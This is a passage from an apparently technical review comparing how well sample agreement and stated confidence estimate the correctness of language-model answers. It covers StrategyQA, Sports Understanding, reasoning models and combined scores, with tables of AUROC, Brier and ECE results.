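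Lyu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which compares only final answers and ignores the steps before them. A user who controls the wording can sometimes avoid the problem by asking an open question. "Which Albany has the most people?" allows more wrong answers than "Is Albany, Georgia, the most populous Albany?", so errors can differ from one another. Rewording won't help if the model consistently gives the same wrong city.

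A model that favors "yes" or "no" can also give consistent answers without knowing the right ones. *Hob-VL* (2026), a test of yes/no reasoning about images, includes an extreme case. With its long reasoning switched off, the model GLM answered "yes" to 98.6% of the questions in one part of the test. It gave conflicting answers on only 1.67% of the question pairs, yet its accuracy was 50.37%. In another part, switching the reasoning on made the model more accurate but less consistent. The share of pairs with two right answers rose from 39% to 45%, while the share with conflicting answers rose from 19% to 36%.

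These conflicts are between paired questions, not repeated runs, but a model that nearly always answers "yes" would also agree with itself on nearly every run. On multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options reveals a preference for one letter. The nearest equivalent for yes/no questions is to ask the reverse question as well. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is A no larger than B?", its "yes" means little, even if it gives the same answer on every run.

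### What the Brier scores can and cannot settle

All three agreement formulas rank yes/no questions in the same order, so gaps between their Brier scores come only from scale. If a share A of the runs gives the most common answer, the rest all give the other one, so the first-minus-second distance is

$$A - (1 - A) = 2A - 1$$

First-minus-second beat agreement by 0.035 in Brier score on GPT-3.5 and lost by 0.043 on Codex.

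Because the two scores differ only in scale, their Brier scores together reveal something about accuracy. Let d be the share of runs that dissent from the majority. For a right majority answer, the squared errors are d² for agreement and 4d² for first-minus-second. For a wrong one, they are (1 − d)² and (1 − 2d)². Doubling the first error and subtracting the second leaves −2d² for a right answer and 1 − 2d² for a wrong one. Averaged over all questions, this gives

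$$\text{error rate} = 2\,\text{Brier}_{\text{agreement}} - \text{Brier}_{\text{first minus second}} + 2\,\overline{d^2}$$

The last term can't be negative, so the first two give a minimum error rate. In Lyu and colleagues' StrategyQA results, this minimum is 17% for Codex, 20% for GPT-4 and 45% for GPT-3.5. The figure for GPT-3.5 is surprisingly high, since the model got only about 32% wrong in Zhou and colleagues' test. GPT-3.5 may have done poorly with some of Lyu and colleagues' five prompt styles. It may also have given many replies that were neither yes nor no, in which case the formula doesn't strictly apply.

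Stated confidence could have won on both models without containing any information about which answers were right. If 45% of GPT-3.5's answers are wrong, a model that reports 84% confidence every time would have a Brier score of about 0.33, the same as GPT-3.5's phrases. If 21% of GPT-4's answers are wrong, replying "almost certain" every time, which counts as 95%, would score about 0.19, slightly better than GPT-4's 0.195.

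Codex's result is different. Its phrases scored 0.305, worse than a constant 50% estimate, so agreement did not need to be especially good to beat them.

### Why stated confidence is weak here too

Stated confidence doesn't depend on how many wrong answers are possible, so the yes/no format alone can't explain its poor results. Part of the reason is probably that Geva and colleagues filtered out questions that small models could answer. Those would have included many that a larger model gets right and is rightly sure of. With fewer such questions, it is harder for any confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones.

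The hidden steps probably matter too. A model that replies "No, 90%" straight away has rated its answer without writing down the facts behind it. If that is a problem, then reasoning step by step should improve stated confidence on StrategyQA more than on school maths problems, which supply the facts in the question. Zhou and colleagues' AUROCs fit this prediction:

| Model | StrategyQA: plain | StrategyQA: step-by-step | School maths: plain | School maths: step-by-step |
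|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.533 | 0.564 | 0.558 | 0.562 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.588 | 0.646 | 0.537 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.556 | 0.688 | 0.520 | 0.521 |

On StrategyQA, the gains are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.13, and on school maths none exceeds 0.014. The comparison is imperfect because the stronger models solve nearly all the maths problems when they reason step by step, and then report almost the same confidence for every answer. Still, anyone asking for a stated confidence on questions like these should let the model reason first.

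Even then, writing out the steps can't expose a false belief. A model that has the wrong date for an invention will write it down, draw a valid conclusion from it and report high confidence.

Asking about both answers may help, because a model can give "yes" a high rating without accounting for the evidence for "no". On GPT-3.5, the top-K prompt had an AUROC of 0.613 and an ECE of 0.140, compared with 0.528 and 0.260 for the plain prompt. Neither prompt asks for reasoning, so this comparison is fairer than the one with the step-by-step prompt. The Llama 3 result suggests the opposite, but it is hard to interpret because the prompt asked for five guesses. For a yes/no question, it makes sense to ask for two guesses, with probabilities that add up to 1.

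The user can also ask for the model's confidence in each answer separately. One part of Wang and Zhang's DiNCo method divides the stated confidence in an answer by the total for that answer and its rivals whenever the total exceeds 1. They list DiNCo as a method for open questions, but the division is easy to apply to yes/no questions. If a model gives 90% to "yes" and, when asked separately, 80% to "no", its confidence in "yes" becomes 0.9/1.7, or 0.53, instead of the 0.9 the plain prompt would have reported. If it gives 90% and 10%, the total is 1, so the 0.9 doesn't change.

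### Sports Understanding, a second yes/no test

If agreement is weak because of the yes/no format, it should also do poorly on other yes/no questions. Each Sports Understanding question asks whether an invented sentence about sport is plausible, for example "Lebron James hit the turnaround jumper". Lyu and colleagues tested 977 of these questions. The last column shows the minimum error rate calculated with the formula.

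| Model | Agreement | First minus second | Phrases | Percentages | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.068 | **0.062** | 0.346 | 0.075 | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.101 | **0.095** | 0.326 | 0.151 | 11% |
| GPT-4 | **0.031** | **0.031** | 0.160 | 0.100 | 3% |

Here agreement beats both forms of stated confidence on all three models. A yes/no format is therefore no bar to a good Brier score.

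However, most of the improvement over StrategyQA may come from better accuracy. If GPT-4 got 3.1% of the questions wrong and all its runs always agreed, agreement would score exactly 0.031 but be useless for ranking. The phrases did badly because Codex must have attached low confidence to many correct answers, since it scored 0.346 despite probably being right about nine times in ten.

AUROC doesn't reward accuracy in this way, and agreement scored no better on sports than on StrategyQA. Xiong and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.603 for GPT-4 on Sports Understanding, compared with 0.654 on StrategyQA and 0.844 on school maths, all with the same prompt and five runs. So the format explanation still holds for ranking, but it is incomplete, because GPT-4's agreement did about as poorly on law questions with four options and worse on business ethics.

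Stated confidence also varied widely on the sports questions. With the plain prompt, its AUROC ranged from 0.432 on GPT-3.5 to 0.600 on GPT-4. With step-by-step reasoning, Zhou and colleagues got 0.627 from GPT-3.5 and 0.741 from Llama 3, the best result for a single score on either yes/no set.

Differences in the prompts probably explain some of the conflict between the studies. Lyu and colleagues showed each model ten solved examples, which make clear what counts as plausible. Zhou and colleagues gave none, and GPT-3.5 got only 63.3% of the sports questions right. Adding a few solved examples may help users more, by raising accuracy, than switching confidence measures.

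### Newer models

No one appears to have published a comparison of the two scores on StrategyQA for any model from 2025 or 2026. The most recent seems to be Zhou and colleagues' test of Llama 3, a 2024 model. The 2026 comparisons by Wang and Zhang, Del and colleagues, and Ding all used other questions.

Indirect evidence suggests that agreement has not become more useful on yes/no questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched long reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 samples on five test sets. With reasoning on, two wrong answers were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On questions with fixed options, the models concentrated their answers on fewer options. Wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so reasoning can't raise that rate. But if reasoning also makes a model favour one of the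 two answers more strongly, more of its wrong answers will come with full agreement across samples.

Anyone who runs the missing test should recheck the answer key first, because wrong labels lower the measured AUROC more when a model is more accurate. If 4% of the labels were wrong and a model truly got 97% of the questions right, even a perfect confidence score would have a measured AUROC of only 0.71.

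## How the kind of model changes the ranking

On the same StrategyQA questions, agreement had a better Brier score than stated confidence with Codex, but a worse one with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' training may explain such differences. Developers train models to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer, and since late 2024 many have also trained them to reason at length before answering. Either kind of training could affect both agreement and stated confidence.

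### Instructions and human feedback

A base model has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its token probabilities can be well calibrated, because this training rewards it for matching how often each token comes next. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good replies, and often add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of reply people preferred. Brier wanted a forecasting score to give its best result to an honest estimate, and Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that RLHF rewards lack this property. A model can get a higher reward by putting nearly all its probability on one pleasing answer. Agreement between sampled answers would then become less reliable too, because the model draws them from the same probabilities.

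*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than answer probabilities in models with this training. Those probabilities included the share of several samples that gave an answer, as explained in *LLM確信度推定の実証分析* (石井, 井之上 and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese study that uses the same prompts on newer models. The 2023 result therefore partly favors stated confidence over agreement between samples, but only on calibration.

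Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version tests the effect of the training more directly. Lyu and colleagues measured agreement on both versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The Brier score was 0.183 for the base model and 0.216 for the tuned one, so agreement was less reliable after tuning. But this is only one pair of models, and a Brier score can also worsen because a model makes more mistakes.

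石井 and colleagues compared agreement across ten samples with three ways of asking for stated confidence: a plain prompt, a request for the two best guesses, and a step-by-step prompt. They assumed that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had gone through reinforcement learning on human preferences, and that Microsoft's Phi-4 had not. OpenAI and Meta haven't published the details. The SciQ questions are single-hop, meaning they need one fact. The other two sets are multi-hop and need about two facts in sequence. The table gives AUROCs. For stated confidence, it shows the result from whichever of the three prompts did best.

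| Model | SciQ: agreement | stated | 2WikiMultiHopQA: agreement | stated | JEMHopQA (Japanese): agreement | stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 0.74 | **0.75** | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.62 | **0.76** | **0.68** | 0.63 | 0.78 | **0.80** |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.66 | 0.66 | – | – | 0.74 | **0.77** |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.59 | **0.69** | 0.62 | **0.69** | **0.69** | 0.68 |
| Phi-4 | **0.79** | 0.70 | – | – | **0.79** | 0.70 |

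Stated confidence was scored using the best of three prompts, picked after the results were known, which inflates its score. It still scored 0.09 lower than agreement on both of Phi-4's test sets. On the other models, it scored higher than agreement in six of nine comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in two.

石井 and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the other models to report low confidence when they are unsure. The SciQ results don't fit this explanation well. With the plain prompt, stated confidence ranked Phi-4's answers at least as well as the other models' (0.70, against 0.62 to 0.69). The main difference was in agreement, which scored 0.79 for Phi-4 and 0.59 to 0.66 for the others. So on these questions, the gap between the groups comes from how informative the samples are, as it did with the Mistral pair. The gap could also be a trait of Phi-4, since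 it is the only model in the second group.

The step-by-step prompt also affected the models differently. On JEMHopQA, it raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.77 to 0.80 for GPT-4.1 mini, from 0.69 to 0.77 for GPT-4.1 nano and from 0.56 to 0.68 for Llama 4. It lowered Phi-4's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.57, even though the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 53%. 石井 and colleagues think Phi-4 became uniformly confident once it wrote out its reasoning.

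### Three reasoning models on 17 tasks

Reasoning models get further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B ten times on every question in 17 tasks: GSM8K, AIME, GPQA Diamond and 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro. They drew two, five or eight of the ten runs at random, computed both scores from those runs, and repeated the draw many times. The table gives the average AUROC over tasks and models.

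| Score | Runs | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Stated confidence | 5 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.723 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |

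For the same number of runs, stated confidence leads in every column. With eight runs, it also leads for all three models in all three areas, although its lead for DeepSeek in the humanities is only 0.003.

The gap between stated confidence and agreement shrinks with more runs, from 0.092 to 0.028 in STEM and from 0.071 to 0.013 in the humanities. With two runs, agreement has only two possible values, so many answers tie. Outside mathematics, stated confidence hardly improves after five runs, while agreement is still improving at eight. Agreement might catch up with more runs, but few people would pay for twenty long chains of reasoning per question.

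### Tasks where agreement still leads

Del and colleagues' conclusion that agreement doesn't overtake stated confidence within eight runs is true of the averages, but agreement leads on four of the 17 tasks at eight runs. The table shows those four tasks and the three where stated confidence leads by the most.

| Task | Stated, 2 runs | Agreement, 2 runs | Stated, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
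| Law | 0.585 | **0.614** | 0.594 | **0.668** |
| AIME | 0.672 | **0.826** | 0.817 | **0.900** |
| Physics | **0.761** | 0.706 | 0.786 | **0.794** |
| Engineering | **0.809** | 0.746 | 0.830 | **0.835** |
| Mathematics (MMLU-Pro) | **0.811** | 0.661 | **0.849** | 0.776 |
| Computer science | **0.742** | 0.623 | **0.760** | 0.688 |
| Business | **0.812** | 0.663 | **0.832** | 0.763 |

Law is the best-supported exception. On 1,101 law questions, agreement leads with two, five and eight runs and for all three models. With five runs, agreement's AUROC of 0.655 is almost the same as in Xiong and colleagues' law tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the question sets differ. The AUROC of stated confidence stays near 0.59 however many runs are averaged, so the individual confidence scores seem to hold little information about which answers are right.

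The AIME result is much weaker evidence. With eight runs, gpt-oss-20b gets 98% of the 60 problems right, so its AUROC depends on about one wrong answer. Qwen3 makes about eight mistakes and DeepSeek about fifteen. DeepSeek, which has the most mistakes to rank, is the only model on which stated confidence scores higher than agreement (0.952 against 0.897). Del and colleagues used their epistemic instruction for this comparison, although simpler wording had worked much better on AIME. In physics and engineering, agreement leads by 0.008 and 0.005, which is about as large as the standard deviations of the scores.

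Averages over models can hide large differences between them. On GSM8K with eight runs, the two scores are close for gpt-oss-20b (0.769 for stated confidence, 0.759 for agreement) and for DeepSeek (0.780 and 0.767). For Qwen3, stated confidence scores 0.777 and agreement only 0.597. Agreement would score 0.597 if all eight runs agreed on about 80% of Qwen3's errors and nearly all of its right answers. Qwen3's answers were marked wrong on only about 57 of the 1,319 problems, and some of those may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make consistently correct answers look like repeated errors. Sampling temperature doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3 and DeepSeek both ran at 0.6. Someone who tested agreement on gpt-oss-20b and then switched to Qwen3 would lose most of the measure's value, and the earlier test wouldn't have shown this.

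### The same model with reasoning on and off

These models differ from GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 in size, training data and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. That requires varying the reasoning within the same model.

Del and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b at high and low effort. For the same total number of tokens, agreement between runs was a weaker measure of uncertainty at high effort. Part of the difference may come from the number of runs rather than from the reasoning. Low-effort runs are shorter, so the same number of tokens allows many more of them, and more runs make agreement less noisy.

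Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a switch that turns long reasoning on or off without changing the model's learned parameters. Althoubi ran the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions eight times per question in each mode, with the same temperature and prompts. The table gives the error collision (how often two wrong answers to the same question match) on each of the five test sets.

| Test set | 8B: off | 8B: on | 32B: off | 32B: on |
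|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Like AIME, MATH-500 and AMC are sets of competition maths problems with open answers. Turning reasoning on raised the collision in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave 522 different answers in total with reasoning off and 339 with it on.

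One objection is that the two modes make mistakes on different questions. Collision can be measured only on questions with at least two wrong answers, and on MATH-500 the 8B model had 117 such questions with reasoning off but only 25 with it on. Those 25 might be questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes made at least two errors. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough of these questions, and collision rose with reasoning on in all nine, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 in the full comparison.

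The individual rows of the table are less certain. The 95% interval for the rise on MATH-500 with the 8B model runs from −0.04 to 0.29, and four of the ten intervals include zero. The conclusion depends on all ten differences having the same sign, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand if the comparisons were independent. They aren't fully independent, because they come from two related models answering the same questions.

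When no run gets a question right, the collision determines the range in which agreement must lie. At the 8B model's averages for MMLU-Pro, that range is 0.60–0.78 with reasoning off and 0.75–0.86 with it on. Higher agreement on wrong answers makes them harder to tell from right ones.

However, reasoning also leaves fewer wrong answers to detect. When most runs are right, the vote is nearly always right too, so the spread of the errors matters only on the other questions. Althoubi counted the questions on which three or fewer of the eight runs were right, and their share fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average with reasoning on. A user who wants as few mistakes as possible is better off with reasoning on, even if agreement then detects a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

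Althoubi also measured the AUROC of agreement directly, and it was lower with reasoning on than off. On MATH-500, it fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the 8B model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the 32B model. On the other four test sets combined, it fell more, from 0.869 to 0.805 for the 8B model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the 32B model. But the combined figures partly reflect differences in accuracy between the test sets. With reasoning off, the 8B model got 19% of the AIME answers and 76% of the MMLU-Pro answers right, so a measure could raise its AUROC just by scoring MMLU-Pro answers higher than AIME answers. With reasoning on, the model got 72% and 83% right, so this advantage mostly disappears.

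Separate figures for the two multiple-choice sets avoid this problem:

| Test set | 8B: off | 8B: on | 32B: off | 32B: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.735 | 0.742 | 0.772 | 0.773 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.852 | 0.723 | 0.868 | 0.771 |

Reasoning made agreement a clearly worse uncertainty measure on MMLU-Pro and no worse on GPQA, although collision rose on both. Higher collision is therefore not enough to predict how the ranking will change, because agreement on right answers can rise at the same time and offset it.

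### Does reasoning improve stated confidence or inflate it?

Althoubi's experiment can help explain why agreement might weaken, but it didn't include stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. On six test sets, the reasoning models' stated confidence had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

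Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of this. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and its counterpart GLM-4 got 64%, yet stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.721 for GLM-Z1 and 0.643 for GLM-4. In the three exceptions, the instruction-tuned model had the higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues found that these models tended to say 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the options and 85% when they had to pick the nearest one. They call this an unearned advantage, but it is just as useful as any other to a user who only needs to know which answers to check.

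The two models in each of these pairs also had different training. Qwen3 should have been the exception, because its reasoning can be switched on or off, but Yoon and colleagues list identical results for Qwen3 with reasoning on and for QwQ, a separate model, on every test set and measure. One set of figures may have been copied by mistake, so the Qwen3 comparison is best left out.

Yoon and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by editing one model's reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 to remove certain parts of the reasoning that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had written for trivia questions, then had R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answer again from what was left.

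| Reasoning on TriviaQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without hedging words | 72.6% | 0.109 | **0.837** |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives the model had considered and rejected made its stated confidence worse on both measures but barely changed accuracy. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model overconfident but improved its ranking of answers. This fits Del and colleagues' finding that a judge told to look for hedging did worst.

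Instruction-tuned models can benefit too. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of such reasoning in the prompt, GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796 and its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Two other models also improved. The gains depend on which baseline is used. Qwen2.5's AUROC on NonambigQA rose from 0.658 to 0.696, but it had scored 0.720 without examples in the main comparison.

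Podolak and Verma (2025, *Read Your Own Mind*) varied how long an R1-Distill model could reason on 270 questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 without reasoning and 0.88 with up to 3,500 tokens of reasoning. On questions that only asked for a fact, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy barely changed (51% and 53%).

They compared this with semantic entropy over ten answers sampled without reasoning, using about 220 tokens in total. Semantic entropy reached 0.88, while stated confidence after a similar number of reasoning tokens reached 0.72. The sampled answers were much less accurate (37% versus 55%), so the two scores were computed on different sets of answers. A user who also needs good answers may prefer to use the tokens for reasoning.

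Podolak and Verma propose that a model cannot reliably estimate its own uncertainty until it has written out some alternatives, and that the confidence it then states mostly summarizes that text. In support, they found that a second model could recover similar confidence scores from the reasoning alone. Del and colleagues likewise suggest that one long run may already contain some of the uncertainty that used to appear only across several runs. If so, a single cause could make stated confidence more informative and agreement between runs less informative. A reasoning model tries several answers within each run and settles on one, so its final answers vary less from run to run, while the text before them still shows how close the decision was. This is a plausible reading of separate experiments, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

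Mei and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion, that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five test sets and found that the models often reported more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. The models were poorly calibrated on StrategyQA, GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of hard factual questions).

Their evidence for that conclusion is narrower than it seems. When they raised the reasoning effort of Claude and o3-mini from low to high, calibration improved on average. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. Calibration got worse on SimpleQA, where extra reasoning added little accuracy, and on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on those questions is zero by definition, so the ECE equals the average stated confidence, which rose by 7 percentage points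 for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

More reasoning made the models more confident in mistakes they couldn't fix. This doesn't show that stated confidence became worse at ranking answers, because confidence in right answers may have risen by more. Mei and colleagues didn't report AUROC, and they had no models without reasoning for comparison.

The two sides also compared different amounts of reasoning. Yoon and colleagues, and Podolak and Verma, mostly compared some reasoning with none, while Mei and colleagues compared a lot with a little. Most of the benefit may come early in the reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning after they had finished, calibration didn't reliably improve. 石井 and colleagues found a similar pattern with DeepSeek-R1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.45 without reasoning to 0.71 with about 500 tokens, then fell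 slightly to 0.67 with about 900.

Reasoning models still mostly state high confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to maths problems from Qwen3-8B and two other small models. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 50%, and most wrong answers also came with high confidence. They then trained Qwen3-8B further, rewarding right answers and penalising the squared error of its stated confidence. The ECE fell, but the AUROC didn't rise, because the model mainly shifted its stated confidence among a few numbers it used often.

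Stated confidence isn't a pure estimate of correctness in reasoning models either. Kumaran measured the gap between how well it predicts commitment and how well it predicts correctness. The median gap was 0.16 for reasoning models and 0.13 for the others, a difference well within chance. But in reasoning models, token probabilities no longer clearly beat stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence did better in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two.

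### How much of the reversal comes from reasoning

Agreement won most of the earlier comparisons on instruction-tuned models, and stated confidence won most of Del and colleagues' comparisons on reasoning models. Some of this reversal comes from the number of runs, because the earlier studies usually gave agreement more runs than stated confidence. When agreement gets eight runs and stated confidence gets one, agreement wins on the reasoning models too, by 0.081 in mathematics, 0.017 in STEM and 0.028 in the humanities. When 石井 and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on three test sets, agreement across ten samples scored 0.73, 0.81 and 0.73, while the best single stated confidence scored 0.71, 0.74 and 0.69 and used far fewer tokens.

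Unequal numbers of runs can't explain the whole difference. On school maths with GPT-3.5, agreement led a single step-by-step stated confidence by 0.38. In Del and colleagues' test, averaging eight stated confidences on similar problems added only 0.088, much too little to close that gap. The mistakes also differ. GPT-3.5 got about a fifth of these problems wrong, and if the usual explanation is right, most of its errors were slips that led to different wrong answers on different runs. The reasoning models got about 5% wrong, and those errors are more likely to come from confusing problems or mistakes in the answer key.

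Comparing both scores on the same weights, with reasoning on and off and the same number of runs, would settle the matter, but no one appears to have published that experiment. The gpt-oss-20b test comes closest, but it matched tokens rather than runs. Anyone with a model like Qwen3 could run each question eight times in each mode with a prompt that asks for a confidence, then compare the four AUROCs separately for each type of question. Following Althoubi, they should repeat the analysis on questions that both modes sometimes get wrong. Until someone does this, changing a model's reasoning setting is a good reason to test both scores again.

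## Combining the two scores

Combining stated confidence and agreement ranks answers better than either score alone only if the two scores are wrong on different questions. If both are high for the same wrong answers, averaging them leaves those answers at the top.

The two scores may miss different errors. Agreement between sampled answers misses errors that the model repeats, and in Tan and colleagues' tests, asking the model about its answer caught some of these. But two scores can also differ because one is mostly noise, so a low correlation between them doesn't guarantee that combining them will help.

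A second score can also help by breaking ties. With two runs, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1. Suppose the two runs match each other for 90% of the right answers and 49% of the wrong ones. If we pair a random right answer with a random wrong one, agreement puts them in the correct order 46% of the time, reverses them 5% of the time and ties them 49% of the time, for an AUROC of 0.70. If stated confidence correctly orders three quarters of the tied pairs, the AUROC rises to 0.83.

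### Three formulas

In the earlier example of Henry's bike trip, six of the ten runs ended in 25 miles, with an average stated confidence of 0.93. Suppose the three runs that ended in 40 miles had stated confidences of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.80, and the one that ended in 45 miles had 0.55.

Del and colleagues use a weighted average:

$$\text{Combined} = \lambda \cdot \text{Agreement} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{Stated confidence}$$

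With equal weights (λ = 0.5), 25 miles scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.93, or 0.77.

Xiong and colleagues proposed Avg-Conf, which counts votes in proportion to their stated confidence:

$$\text{Avg-Conf} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\, c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i}$$

Here $a$ is the answer to score, and $a_i$ and $c_i$ are the answer and confidence from run $i$. The confidences add up to 560 for the six runs that answered 25 miles and 850 for all ten runs, so the score is 0.66. If all the runs agree, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the score is 1, whatever the stated confidences are. Ten identical answers at 40% each would score 1, whereas the weighted average would give them 0.7. Avg-Conf therefore ignores stated confidence when every run repeats the same error, which is when agreement most needs to be supplemented.

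Pair-Rank, also from Xiong and colleagues, works with the top-K prompt and uses only the order of the guesses. They suspected that a model's ranking of two answers might be more accurate than the percentages it attaches to them. The method looks for the set of probabilities that best explains the observed orders, assuming that answer u comes before answer v with probability

$$\frac{P(u)}{P(u) + P(v)}$$

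Suppose three replies list the distances in the orders (25, 40, 45), (25, 45, 40) and (40, 25, 45). The best fit is 0.70 for 25 miles, 0.22 for 40 and 0.07 for 45.

### Two runs of a reasoning model

Del and colleagues got a higher AUROC by averaging the two scores with equal weights over two runs than by averaging eight stated confidences. The table gives the average AUROC for their three reasoning models.

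| Score | Runs | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 5 | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
| Combined | 8 | **0.884** | **0.820** | **0.770** |

Combining the two scores over two runs improves on a single stated confidence by 0.129 in mathematics and by 0.064 in both STEM and the humanities. Part of this gain comes from the extra run. Compared with the better single score from the same two runs, combining adds 0.108 in mathematics, 0.044 in STEM and 0.045 in the humanities.

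The larger gain in mathematics comes mostly from the 60 AIME problems. On these, combining the scores improves on stated confidence from two runs by 0.223. Stated confidence performed poorly on AIME with the instruction used for this comparison. The improvement is 0.044 on the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro and 0.058 on GSM8K, close to the gains in other subjects. The averages therefore make the evidence that the scores combine especially well in mathematics look stronger than it is.

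The combined score from two runs beats the better single score from eight runs on 14 of the 17 tasks. The exceptions are law (0.654 against 0.668), AIME (0.895 against 0.900) and GPQA (0.803 against 0.808). When all the scores use eight runs, the combined score has the highest average on every task.

Combining the two scores also protects against choosing the wrong one. For Qwen3 on GSM8K, where agreement over eight runs was a weak measure of uncertainty, the combined score reached 0.780, about the same as stated confidence alone.

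Del and colleagues also measured how often the two scores put a pair of questions in the same order, using the rank correlation Kendall's τ. The correlation was lower in mathematics than in STEM or the humanities, and it rose in every domain as they added runs. Combining the scores helped most where the correlation was lowest. This fits the idea that the scores contain different information, but agreement between two runs is noisy, and noise also lowers correlation. Some of the benefit of combining the scores with two runs therefore comes from reducing noise, which more runs would also do.

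With two, five or eight runs, changing the weight on each score hardly affected AUROC, which fell only when one score was left out entirely. For two runs, this is largely because many answers tie on agreement. If every stated confidence lies between 0.8 and 1, any weight on agreement from 0.29 up to, but not including, 1 puts the answers in the same order. Answers whose two runs match come first, and stated confidence sorts the answers within the matching and non-matching groups.

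These results cover ranking only. There is no reason to expect an equal average of two miscalibrated scores to be a good probability, so anyone who needs calibration still has to fit the average to questions with known answers. None of the 17 tasks consists of yes/no questions.

### What combining did for GPT-4 in 2023

For yes/no questions, the main evidence is an older test by Xiong and colleagues, who ran GPT-4 five times with the top-K prompt.

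| Questions | AUROC: agreement | Avg-Conf | Pair-Rank | ECE: agreement | Avg-Conf | Pair-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.654 | **0.705** | 0.621 | 0.135 | 0.059 | **0.035** |
| Sports | 0.603 | **0.648** | 0.619 | 0.134 | 0.106 | **0.028** |
| School maths (GSM8K) | **0.844** | 0.410 | 0.803 | **0.048** | 0.100 | 0.074 |
| Dates | 0.689 | **0.727** | 0.674 | **0.060** | 0.077 | 0.085 |
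| Law | 0.662 | **0.680** | 0.665 | 0.211 | **0.144** | 0.153 |
| Business ethics | 0.563 | **0.844** | 0.676 | 0.132 | 0.202 | **0.038** |

On StrategyQA, Avg-Conf ranked answers better than any published single score, although Zhou and colleagues' combined score later reached 0.745 with Llama 3. Pair-Rank lowered the ECE to 0.035 but ranked answers worse than plain agreement did. The better method depends on whether the user needs a ranking or a probability.

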